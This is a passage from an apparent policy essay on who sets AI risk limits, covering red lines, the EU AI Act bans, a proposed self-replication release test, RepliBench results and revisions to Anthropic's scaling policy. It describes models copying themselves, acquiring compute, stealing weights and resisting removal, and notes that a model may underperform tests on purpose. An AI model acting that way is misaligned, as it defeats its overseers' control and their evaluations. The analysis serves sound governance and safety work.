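A deliberative poll could ask people to choose a specific limit. The organisers would show participants something like the table above, with the consequences of each option. Under the looser limit, the developer would release the model now, with safeguards that stop 90% of the added risk. Under the stricter one, the developer would wait until safeguards stop 99.4%, which might take two years and delay a medical use that participants care about. Experts would supply the estimates and explain their doubts about them. Participants would also decide whether the developer should use the middle estimate or a pessimistic one.

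The organisers could test the answers by describing the same risk in two ways. Half the participants would see it as 0.000018 attacks a year and the other half as one attack in 56,000 years. If the two groups chose very different limits, their answers would reflect the wording more than their values, and the developer should not use them.

The organisers would also need a rule for combining the answers. The obvious one is to use the median, which is the middle limit when all the answers are in order. In the Australian survey, however, half the participants refused a 1% risk even for extraordinary benefits. If the other half would have accepted it, the median would be close to 1%, and those who refused would face that risk too. Requiring agreement from nine in ten would protect more of them, but might set a limit that few models could meet.

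## Red lines: capabilities and uses ruled out in advance

Some people refuse to name any acceptable level of risk. A red line reflects that refusal more directly than a very low risk limit, because it rules out a capability or use no matter how small the developer thinks the risk is or how good its safeguards are.

People use the term "red lines" loosely. Schuett and colleagues told the experts in their OECD survey that red lines are capabilities that are unacceptable "regardless of mitigations", but added that no definition is universally accepted.

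### Lines on capabilities, behaviour and uses

A red line can apply to what a system can do, what it does, or what people do with it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by nine members of the Forum's council on AI, distinguishes behaviour from uses. An AI agent that spies on someone through a webcam breaks a behavioural line, even if it does so to help with a legitimate request. A law against certain kinds of video surveillance restricts uses. Governments would typically enforce a line on uses by punishing people afterwards, but they can require developers to design systems to avoid a forbidden behaviour before release.

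The table applies each kind of rule to self-replication, in which an AI system makes working copies of itself.

| Rule | Example | Can safeguards satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Red line on a capability | No system may be able to set up a copy of itself on outside computers | No; the developer must remove the ability or keep the system back |
| Red line on behaviour | No system may copy itself without permission | Only if they prevent it every time |
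| Red line on a use | Nobody may order a system to spread copies of itself | No; the rule applies to the person |
| Capability threshold | A system that can copy itself needs stronger security before release | Yes |

The behavioural line is stricter than it looks, because an agent that copies itself without permission in one session out of 100,000 will cross it about ten times in a million sessions.

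Even campaigners for red lines sometimes present thresholds as examples of red lines. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 appeal to governments, cites OpenAI's rule that it will halt development of models with critical cyber skills until it has specified adequate safeguards. The word "until" makes this a threshold, so the rule allowed a model like Astra if its safeguards were good enough. At the Seoul summit in 2024, developers likewise promised to define risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

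### Lines drawn by scientists and campaigners

The best-known list came from a meeting of Western and Chinese scientists in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, three of the most prominent computer scientists in the world. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things no AI system should do or be able to do:

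- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines

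This list mixes capabilities and behaviour. The lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid systems that are "able to" do these things, while the line on power forbids actions. The weapons line could be read as either. A chatbot that could explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuses gives nobody practical help unless someone steals the model and removes the refusals.

The scientists wanted developers to bear the burden of showing, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. IDAIS's follow-up, the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specified that developers must show this to their domestic authorities. The scientists also presented the Beijing list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red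 Lines*. The signatories were acting as experts, so their list is not public input, but later campaigns have built on it.

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, launched the Global Call at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. By mid-2026, over 90 organisations and more than 300 prominent people had signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer. The campaign gives examples of possible red lines, from AI control of nuclear weapons to systems that nobody can shut down, but does not endorse any particular one. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also means that signing shows support only for having red lines, not for any specific one.

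The organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. But they convened the workshops themselves, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), which covers one workshop with 76 experts from 16 countries, gives a longer list of seven areas, including AI control of critical infrastructure and "human rights & justice". It notes that not everyone agreed on the specific lines under them.

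Governments have moved slowly. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). That month Finland and Norway led a call to explore an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). Convening states is a much milder response than a ban. President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 24 November, five weeks before the campaign's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to agree on common baselines for the most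 capable systems (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### A ban that the public could keep in place

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* gives the public a more direct role. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch on 22 October 2025, with signatories as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump.

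If a government adopted both conditions, scientists could not lift the ban without the public's agreement. This would give the public far more power than any developer's consultation has offered. The statement includes no way to measure buy-in. Buy-in could mean a referendum, a vote in parliament or a good result in a poll, and a government would also have to decide whether one country's public can consent on behalf of everyone else.

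By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, but these came from people who chose to sign, so a poll is better evidence of what the wider public thinks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, reports a US poll that the institute released with the statement. Of those polled, 64% thought developers should not build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. These results do not support the conclusion of the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", because someone can reject unregulated development and still want their country to build superintelligence first.

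Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. His reading makes it closer to a threshold than a red line, but it differs from the thresholds in company frameworks because no developer could meet its conditions alone.

### Red lines in European law

The EU has gone further than any of these campaigns by writing prohibitions into law. Article 5 of its AI Act forbids companies to put certain systems on the market, so it applies directly to release. The original bans have been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Union's *Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the text of Article 5, which bans, among other things, systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting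 their age or disability, some forms of social scoring, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime.

In 2026 legislators added two bans, which apply from 2 December. One covers realistic intimate images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 included neither. The Council, which represents national governments, introduced them in March 2026 and Parliament added a similar ban, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then xAI's chatbot Grok was under investigation over sexual images. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* argues that the original law's drafters had not foreseen how soon capable image generators would reach the public or how easily people could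 abuse them.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets a red line for some products and a threshold for others. A company may not release an app intended to undress people in photographs, whatever safeguards it adds. For a general image generator, the ban applies only if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Without the exception for safeguards, the law might have banned most image generators, since a system that can draw a realistic person can often draw one without clothes. But the exception requires regulators to decide which safeguards are adequate, a judgment that red lines are meant to avoid.

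### Lines drawn from ordinary people's answers

Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, organisers asked the public how AI could serve the common good. More than 11,000 people took part online, and about 200 expert and civil society organisations contributed separately. The resulting priorities included clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI. Because anyone could take part, the consultation shows that some people outside expert circles want red lines, but not how common that view is. The summit's final statement set no red lines.

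The Collective Intelligence Project runs international surveys called the Global Dialogues. Each round has about 1,000 participants from some 70 countries. Their reports of reality-distorting interactions with AI suggest a red line against systems that draw users into delusions, which the Beijing scientists did not include. But the participants were describing what they had seen, so someone would still have to ask whether they want a ban, better safeguards or a warning label.

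When people do get to discuss a risky use, they often prefer conditions to a ban. For example, participants in the 2025 forum on AI agents wanted agents to ask for approval in riskier uses, which amounts to a threshold. A consultation may have no place for people with more absolute views, as opponents of all AI found in the 2023 ranking of risks.

A survey could use a follow-up question to separate support for a red line from support for a strict threshold. Suppose 480 out of 600 people want to ban any system that can copy itself. The organisers then ask those 480 whether they would accept one with safeguards that prevent 99% of unauthorised copies, and 300 say yes. Only 180 people, 30% of the sample, support a red line. The other 300 want a strict threshold, although journalists would probably report that 80% favour a ban.

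### Turning self-replication into a release test

Self-replication appears in the Beijing statement, the Global Call and the World Economic Forum's list, and three of the 45 people in the OECD's open consultation also raised it. The usual concern is that developers could lose control of a system, because they can shut it down on their own computers but may not be able to find every copy elsewhere.

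The Beijing wording is too broad to test. Ordinary software copies a company's models onto thousands of machines every day, and an agent that did this when asked might break the rule. The table gives a narrower version.

| Step | A possible release test |
|---|---|
| Wording | No released model may be able to set up a working copy of itself on computers outside its developer's control and keep it running for a week without human help |
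| Tasks | Obtain the model's weights; acquire money and computing power; install and start the copy; keep it running after someone tries to remove it |
| Trigger | One complete success in 300 attempts in a sealed-off imitation of the internet |
| Verifier | An accredited outside tester, with access to a version of the model without refusals or filters |
| Consequence | No release, and a pause in development until the model no longer succeeds |

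A few failed attempts prove little. A model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. With 300 attempts, only a model with a success rate of about 1% or less would have at least that chance of failing them all. But 300 week-long trials would be expensive, and a developer with a launch date would press for fewer.

Testers can measure the separate skills more cheaply, but an average of those scores can mislead. Suppose a model succeeds at each of the four tasks 60% of the time. If the tasks are independent, it completes all four in about 13% of attempts (0.6⁴) and has a 75% chance of at least one complete success in ten attempts. Another model scores 90% on three tasks and 2% on acquiring money and computing power. Its average is higher, at 68%, but it completes all four tasks only about 1.5% of the time. A small improvement in its weakest skill would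 greatly increase that rate.

The tester needs a version without safeguards because this is a line on capability, and a model that refuses to copy itself may still be able to. The model may also perform badly on purpose, which is why the Beijing scientists added their line on deception. The experts in the OECD survey would probably approve of most of this design. On the scale from −2 to 2, they gave their highest rating, 1.56, to the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds. They preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to AI companies (0.79) as verifiers. They also agreed that a company should pause development and deployment while a model crosses a red line (1.27), but agreed less strongly with a pause when a model exceeds a capability threshold and the company has no adequate safeguards (0.83).

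Specialists would have to design the tasks, but the public could help decide the rest. A panel could choose how many attempts a model must fail and whether the rule should also cover copies inside the developer's own network. It could also decide whose permission would count, since an engineer's approval may satisfy the company but leave everyone else exposed to a system they never agreed to.

### What happened as scores rose

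The UK AI Security Institute has built tests much like these. Its *RepliBench* (April 2025) divides self-replication into the same four skills and tests them with 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups with ten attempts at each task. It passed 50% on nine groups when only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted. Models could rent computing power and steal weights that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running reliably. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

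The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) reported that success rates on such tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tests measured separate skills in simplified conditions, so a 60% score doesn't mean that a model could escape in 60% of attempts. Developers have since replaced the tested models with more capable ones.

No law made a release depend on these scores, and the institute could publish them but not stop a launch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already on sale when *RepliBench* came out. Nobody had fixed the score at which a developer should stop, so each increase was a reason for concern but did not breach any limit. The Global Call cites forecasts published by Google DeepMind in 2024, which give a median date of 2027 for AI that can replicate and spread across the internet by itself. If that is roughly right, little time is left to agree on a limit before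 a model reaches it.

### Objections to red lines

Critics say that red lines are too vague to enforce, and supporters partly agree. The World Economic Forum paper says a red line should be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere, but admits that some of its own nine examples don't meet these criteria. Whether a chatbot has given meaningful advice on weapons depends on what the user already knew and intended, and countries define discrimination differently. The self-replication test in the table shows that careful drafting can solve part of this problem, but a precise rule is also easier to get around. For example, a model that kept a copy running for six days would pass that test.

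Dual use, where the same skill can help or harm, is harder to handle. The ability to find flaws in software helps attackers break in and defenders make repairs. An agent that can rent a server, install a program and keep it running is useful to almost any software company, and it already has much of what it needs to copy itself. Banning each separate skill would therefore rule out many useful products. Supporters can instead ban the complete sequence, as the test does, or prohibit behaviour rather than capability. The second option lets useful systems reach the market, but the public must again rely on safeguards.

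Another objection is that red lines are worthless unless every major power accepts them, which the American position in 2026 makes unlikely. The Global Call replies that the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 became binding although the largest military powers refused to join. The comparison is encouraging for some lines, such as a ban on intimate images, which can protect people in the countries that adopt it. It is less convincing for self-replication, because a system released in one country could copy itself onto computers in all the others, whereas every country that gives up landmines leaves fewer of them in the ground.

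Finally, whoever draws a line may move it when a model gets close. Google reported that one of its Gemini models had passed an early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the full threshold within months, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025). The company responded by speeding up work on safeguards. Newman and colleagues do not accuse Google of moving the threshold, but they find it "chilling" that the company alone decided where the threshold was, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set such limits, with a margin of safety, and they want developers' plans to include refusing to release a model.

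Legislators change their rules too. The law that added the EU's two new bans also postponed its rules for high-risk systems. But legislators have to publish and vote on any change, and citizens can hold them responsible at the next election. A developer could accept a similar restraint by promising not to reword a red line once it has begun testing a model, and by asking the panel that helped write the line to approve any later change.

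## Responsible Scaling Policies and who gets to write them

The first version of Anthropic's RSP, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that reached a threshold for replicating and adapting on their own. In October 2024, the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which leads only to more tests and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had set the threshold while it was still working out what the threat was, and later decided that such abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not call for the stronger safeguards.

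That may well have been correct. But Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree, because developers write their own safety frameworks, decide when to amend them and judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

### If, then and otherwise

A safety framework consists mostly of rules that require a developer to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. A complete rule also covers what happens if the model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the risk management group SaferAI, recommends that developers commit to pausing development or deployment in that case.

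The table breaks down one rule from Version 3.4, on chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist.

| Part of the rule | What Anthropic wrote | What somebody has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| If | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them | How much help is significant, and whose skills to take as the standard |
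| Then | Anthropic keeps filters at least as robust as its first set, exempts only trusted users, keeps looking for ways around the filters and guards the model against theft | How hard it must be to get past the safeguards |
| Otherwise | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" but does not promise to | Whether anything can justify going ahead |

Specialists can estimate how much a chatbot helps a chemistry graduate, but choosing a graduate as the standard is a value judgement. A rule based on experienced chemists would apply to weaker models, because experts need less help. The "otherwise" part depends least on technical knowledge, and Anthropic has changed it most.

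### Who drafts, signs and objects at Anthropic

Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose consent it does not need. Anthropic publishes the new text, with a list of changes, on or before the day it takes effect. The procedure includes no public draft or comment period, so outsiders may first read a rule on the day it takes effect.

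The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments to the policy, approves decisions on development and release, and interprets the policy when its wording is unclear. This makes one well-informed person answerable for the whole policy, but it also allows that person to help rewrite rules they find inconvenient.

Anthropic's employees are in the best position to object. At least 200 of them receive each Risk Report without redactions. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not answer to that officer. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Everyone else gets a redacted report every three to six months.

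Some outside experts see more of a report than ordinary readers do. Anthropic must commission a full external review if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions would prevent a reader from judging the conclusions. Reviewers receive the report only after the chief executive and the officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing these reviews before the board and the trust consider the report. About once a year, a separate reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

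The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also contains Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. The procedure has no comparable place for public comments.

The trust is the closest thing to an outside check on the policy itself. One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubted that the trust would be a meaningful check. That doubt became less persuasive for Risk Reports in April 2026, when the trust gained the power to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. However, the trust still cannot block a change to the policy.

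Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who had tried to do so for rewards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Outsiders can compare the original wording and deadline with the claimed result, which is more than most developers allow, but they still have to trust Anthropic's judgement that its system met the goal.

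### Twelve frameworks compared

SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. Vague promises ("we may consider") score lower than firm ones ("we will"). One researcher did the initial scoring for three areas, another scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

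Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of the 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best existing practice on every criterion | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

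The last row shows the score an imaginary company would get by copying the best practice already in use for each criterion. That score is three times the median. The largest gap is in governance, which covers who makes decisions, who checks them and what the company reveals. A company could improve most of these by changing its procedures, without new science.

Almost every company scored zero on having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Global Dialogues participants reported chatbots drawing people into delusions, which suggests that public input could help find such risks.

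SaferAI cautions that the scores measure documents and may not reflect practice. They would underrate a careful company that publishes little and overrate one that breaks its promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual report on its tests, although its framework committed it to sharing results. The criteria also reward a company for having a threshold, even one that is far too lenient. SaferAI discloses that it had helped write the framework of one of the companies, G42, which came third with 24%.

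The rankings depend partly on what an assessor counts. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which also considers things like published safety research, scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. SaferAI scored Anthropic 34% based on Version 2.2 of its policy, before the February 2026 rewrite.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Seoul promise

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives decide, and a board committee oversees the executives. The company began rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, and by November it was saying only that determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group.

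That change would lower OpenAI's score under SaferAI's method. If a company promises that a group "will" review every decision, a leaked memo could prove that it skipped one and broke the promise, but if it says only that the group "may" review decisions, it can skip a review without breaking any promise. OpenAI's 2025 public consultation had left out the framework.

SaferAI found that only Google DeepMind's framework included all four of the study's suggested risk areas: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and AI that automates AI research. But the framework scored only 12% on governance. SaferAI criticises phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", from which a reader can't tell who would decide that an update is necessary or whether anyone could object.

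All three companies signed the 2024 Seoul summit commitments. One of these asks companies to explain how, if at all, they involve outsiders, including governments, civil society, academics and the public, in assessing risks, judging whether the company's framework is adequate and checking whether the company follows it. The words "if at all" make this a weak promise, since a company can keep it by saying that it involves nobody.

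Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, experts may comment on risk assessments, and an outside firm or group checks adherence. Outsiders have much less of a role in judging whether the framework itself is adequate, apart from the trust's right to be consulted. The policy gives the public no part in any of these three tasks.

OpenAI involves outsiders most clearly in assessing risk, through its November agreements with four expert evaluators, but these don't bring in the public either. SaferAI's governance area includes audits and transparency, so Google DeepMind's score of 12% suggests that the version of its framework SaferAI assessed explained the role of outsiders least well of the three. Six other signatories, including the French company Mistral AI, had not published a framework when SaferAI did its study.

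Consultation would be a conventional addition to these documents. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most risk management standards include communication and consultation at every stage, from planning to mitigation.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a clear consequence if the company's progress got ahead of its safety measures. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. A company that kept this promise would pause even if its competitors did not.

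Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but made the tests more flexible. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists several times in the first year when it did not follow the letter of its own policy. In one case, it finished its tests three days after the three-month deadline. It responded by extending the interval to six months, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse. This argument is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its lapses, but nobody outside the company had to approve the extension.

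Two smaller updates followed in 2025. One of them, Version 2.2, stated that a particular security level did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. Anthropic explains that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one careful company stops while others continue with weak safeguards, those others set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

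Two promises to delay remain, both for models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

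Suppose three developers reach the threshold within the same month, two with good safeguards and one without. Neither promise applies to the two careful companies, because nobody has a clear lead and not every competitor is careful. This is the kind of race in which the public would probably most want somebody to slow down.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, defends the change. Its author expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments", but notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key promises if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a fair reply to anyone who thought the old policy was unbreakable, but it also supports the critics' point that a promise is not worth much if the company that made it can withdraw it.

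Openness improved. GovAI observes that the new Risk Reports give Anthropic a way to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Readers would then at least know what the company believed, but the policy would give them no way to act on it.

After Anthropic published Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, readers told the company that two passages were unclear, and it clarified both in Version 3.1 in April 2026. One edit made clear that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic said that neither edit significantly changed the policy's substance. Version 3.1 is the only revision in the company's published history that Anthropic credits to readers.

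### A threshold that changed as models approached it

The other passage that confused readers concerned the threshold for automated AI research. This threshold matters because an AI system that speeds up AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner. An earlier version of the policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of entry-level researchers. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

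Version 3.0 took effect two weeks later, and the policy no longer has a threshold for entry-level research. It has one threshold for AI systems with enough access and skill at deception to carry out catastrophic sabotage, and another for automated research on a much larger scale. A developer crosses the research threshold if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the overall rate of progress.

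Version 3.1 specified that "double" refers to the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers. Researchers who work twice as fast may not double progress, because they may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic's example uses "effective scaleup", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in efficiency. If each normally triples in a year, the combined scaleup is 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, a year brings two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

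Version 3.4 narrowed the definition further in July. Suppose new ideas were getting harder to find, so that without AI's help, progress would have slowed to half the normal rate, from a ninefold scaleup each year to a threefold one. If AI then doubled the rate, progress would return to normal. The threshold would not be crossed, despite AI's dramatic effect, because overall progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of a process in which AI improves itself ever faster, and that steady progress would not be evidence of one.

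The reasoning is sound, and people outside the company might have accepted it. But each of these choices affects when Anthropic's strictest obligations begin, and the company made them while its models were getting closer to triggering those obligations.

Four months later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a 10 November amendment to the company's share prospectus, which bases the decision on how fast the company is advancing and on the models it expects to build, not on those it already has. Anthropic's documentation for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

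The duty to commission an external review and the two promises to delay apply when a *model* crosses the threshold. If only the company's overall progress has crossed it, Version 3.4 has the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether those duties have begun.

A company can also do more than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that safety measures could keep up.

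### Should companies write the rules?

Developers' best argument for writing these policies themselves is that the work is technical. In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate tests change so often that it was impractical for its own board to approve them beforehand. By this argument, a panel of citizens could not keep up with tests that change too quickly for the company's directors.

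A panel could decide which harms the rules should cover and what the developer must do when safeguards are not ready, without having to approve the tests themselves. Both decisions can outlast any particular test. Technical difficulty also does not explain why companies have not adopted good practices that their competitors already use. In SaferAI's study, even the top-scoring company could have scored 20 percentage points higher by adopting existing practices.

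Companies also need to move quickly. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, and holding a citizens' assembly before each revision would have been impractical. A comment period would be much less of a burden. Anthropic already gives external reviewers 30 days, and Microsoft AI allowed six weeks for comments on its draft code of conduct. A developer could also tighten rules immediately but publish a draft for comment before loosening them. It could treat changes that are hard to classify, like the new definitions of the research threshold, as loosening.

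In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions from an outside assessment of its research. He accepted that the redactions made the assessment harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was speeding up the work would be commercially damaging and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a good reason to hide some of the evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold, but not to keep the public from helping to choose the threshold, which Anthropic publishes anyway.

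The hardest argument to answer is that a single company that accepts strict public limits may lose customers to one that does not. Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms appear in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, cites the loss of Anthropic's unilateral commitments as one reason he doubts the company. He also objects that Anthropic created, alongside its RSP, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos, and Zvi accepts that the cost was substantial.

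Amodei's examples are evidence of good intentions, but they don't settle who should have the power to decide. Competitors' behaviour might justify going ahead with a risky model, but a company with a product to sell is badly placed to judge when it does. Anthropic comes close to conceding this in Version 3.4, which states that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI "and the societies that govern it".

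California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may encourage companies to promise less and to word their commitments vaguely. SaferAI accepts that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but regards this liability as part of the accountability a framework should provide.

### What embedded evaluators can check

An outside reviewer who sees only a finished report relies on the company to have included everything that matters. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access closer to an employee's. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to having them in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei later proposed requiring them by law, so that independent people could assess whether a company's safety practices and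 risk controls are adequate.

Some promises are almost impossible to check without access to the company's records and staff. When Anthropic announced the delay to its next model in November, it also said that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research aimed at making future ones more capable. Safety work is exempt. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, asks how outsiders would know that the delay had happened, since they never saw the original date. It also notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety work. An evaluator with access to schedules, computing records and staff could check the dates, sample projects labelled as safety work, and report how many also made models more capable.

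An assessment of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, shows what evaluators can learn when they have deep access. It was separate from the embedded evaluator programme. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October 2026, and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

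In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading her colleagues' findings and the RSP, and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

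Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. An earlier version of the prospectus had already warned that the company "may imminently meet" it. METR may have influenced the decision, or Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

The company also controlled what the public could learn from the exercise. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what had been redacted. Readers therefore know what independent reviewers concluded from the evidence, but cannot check the reasoning themselves.

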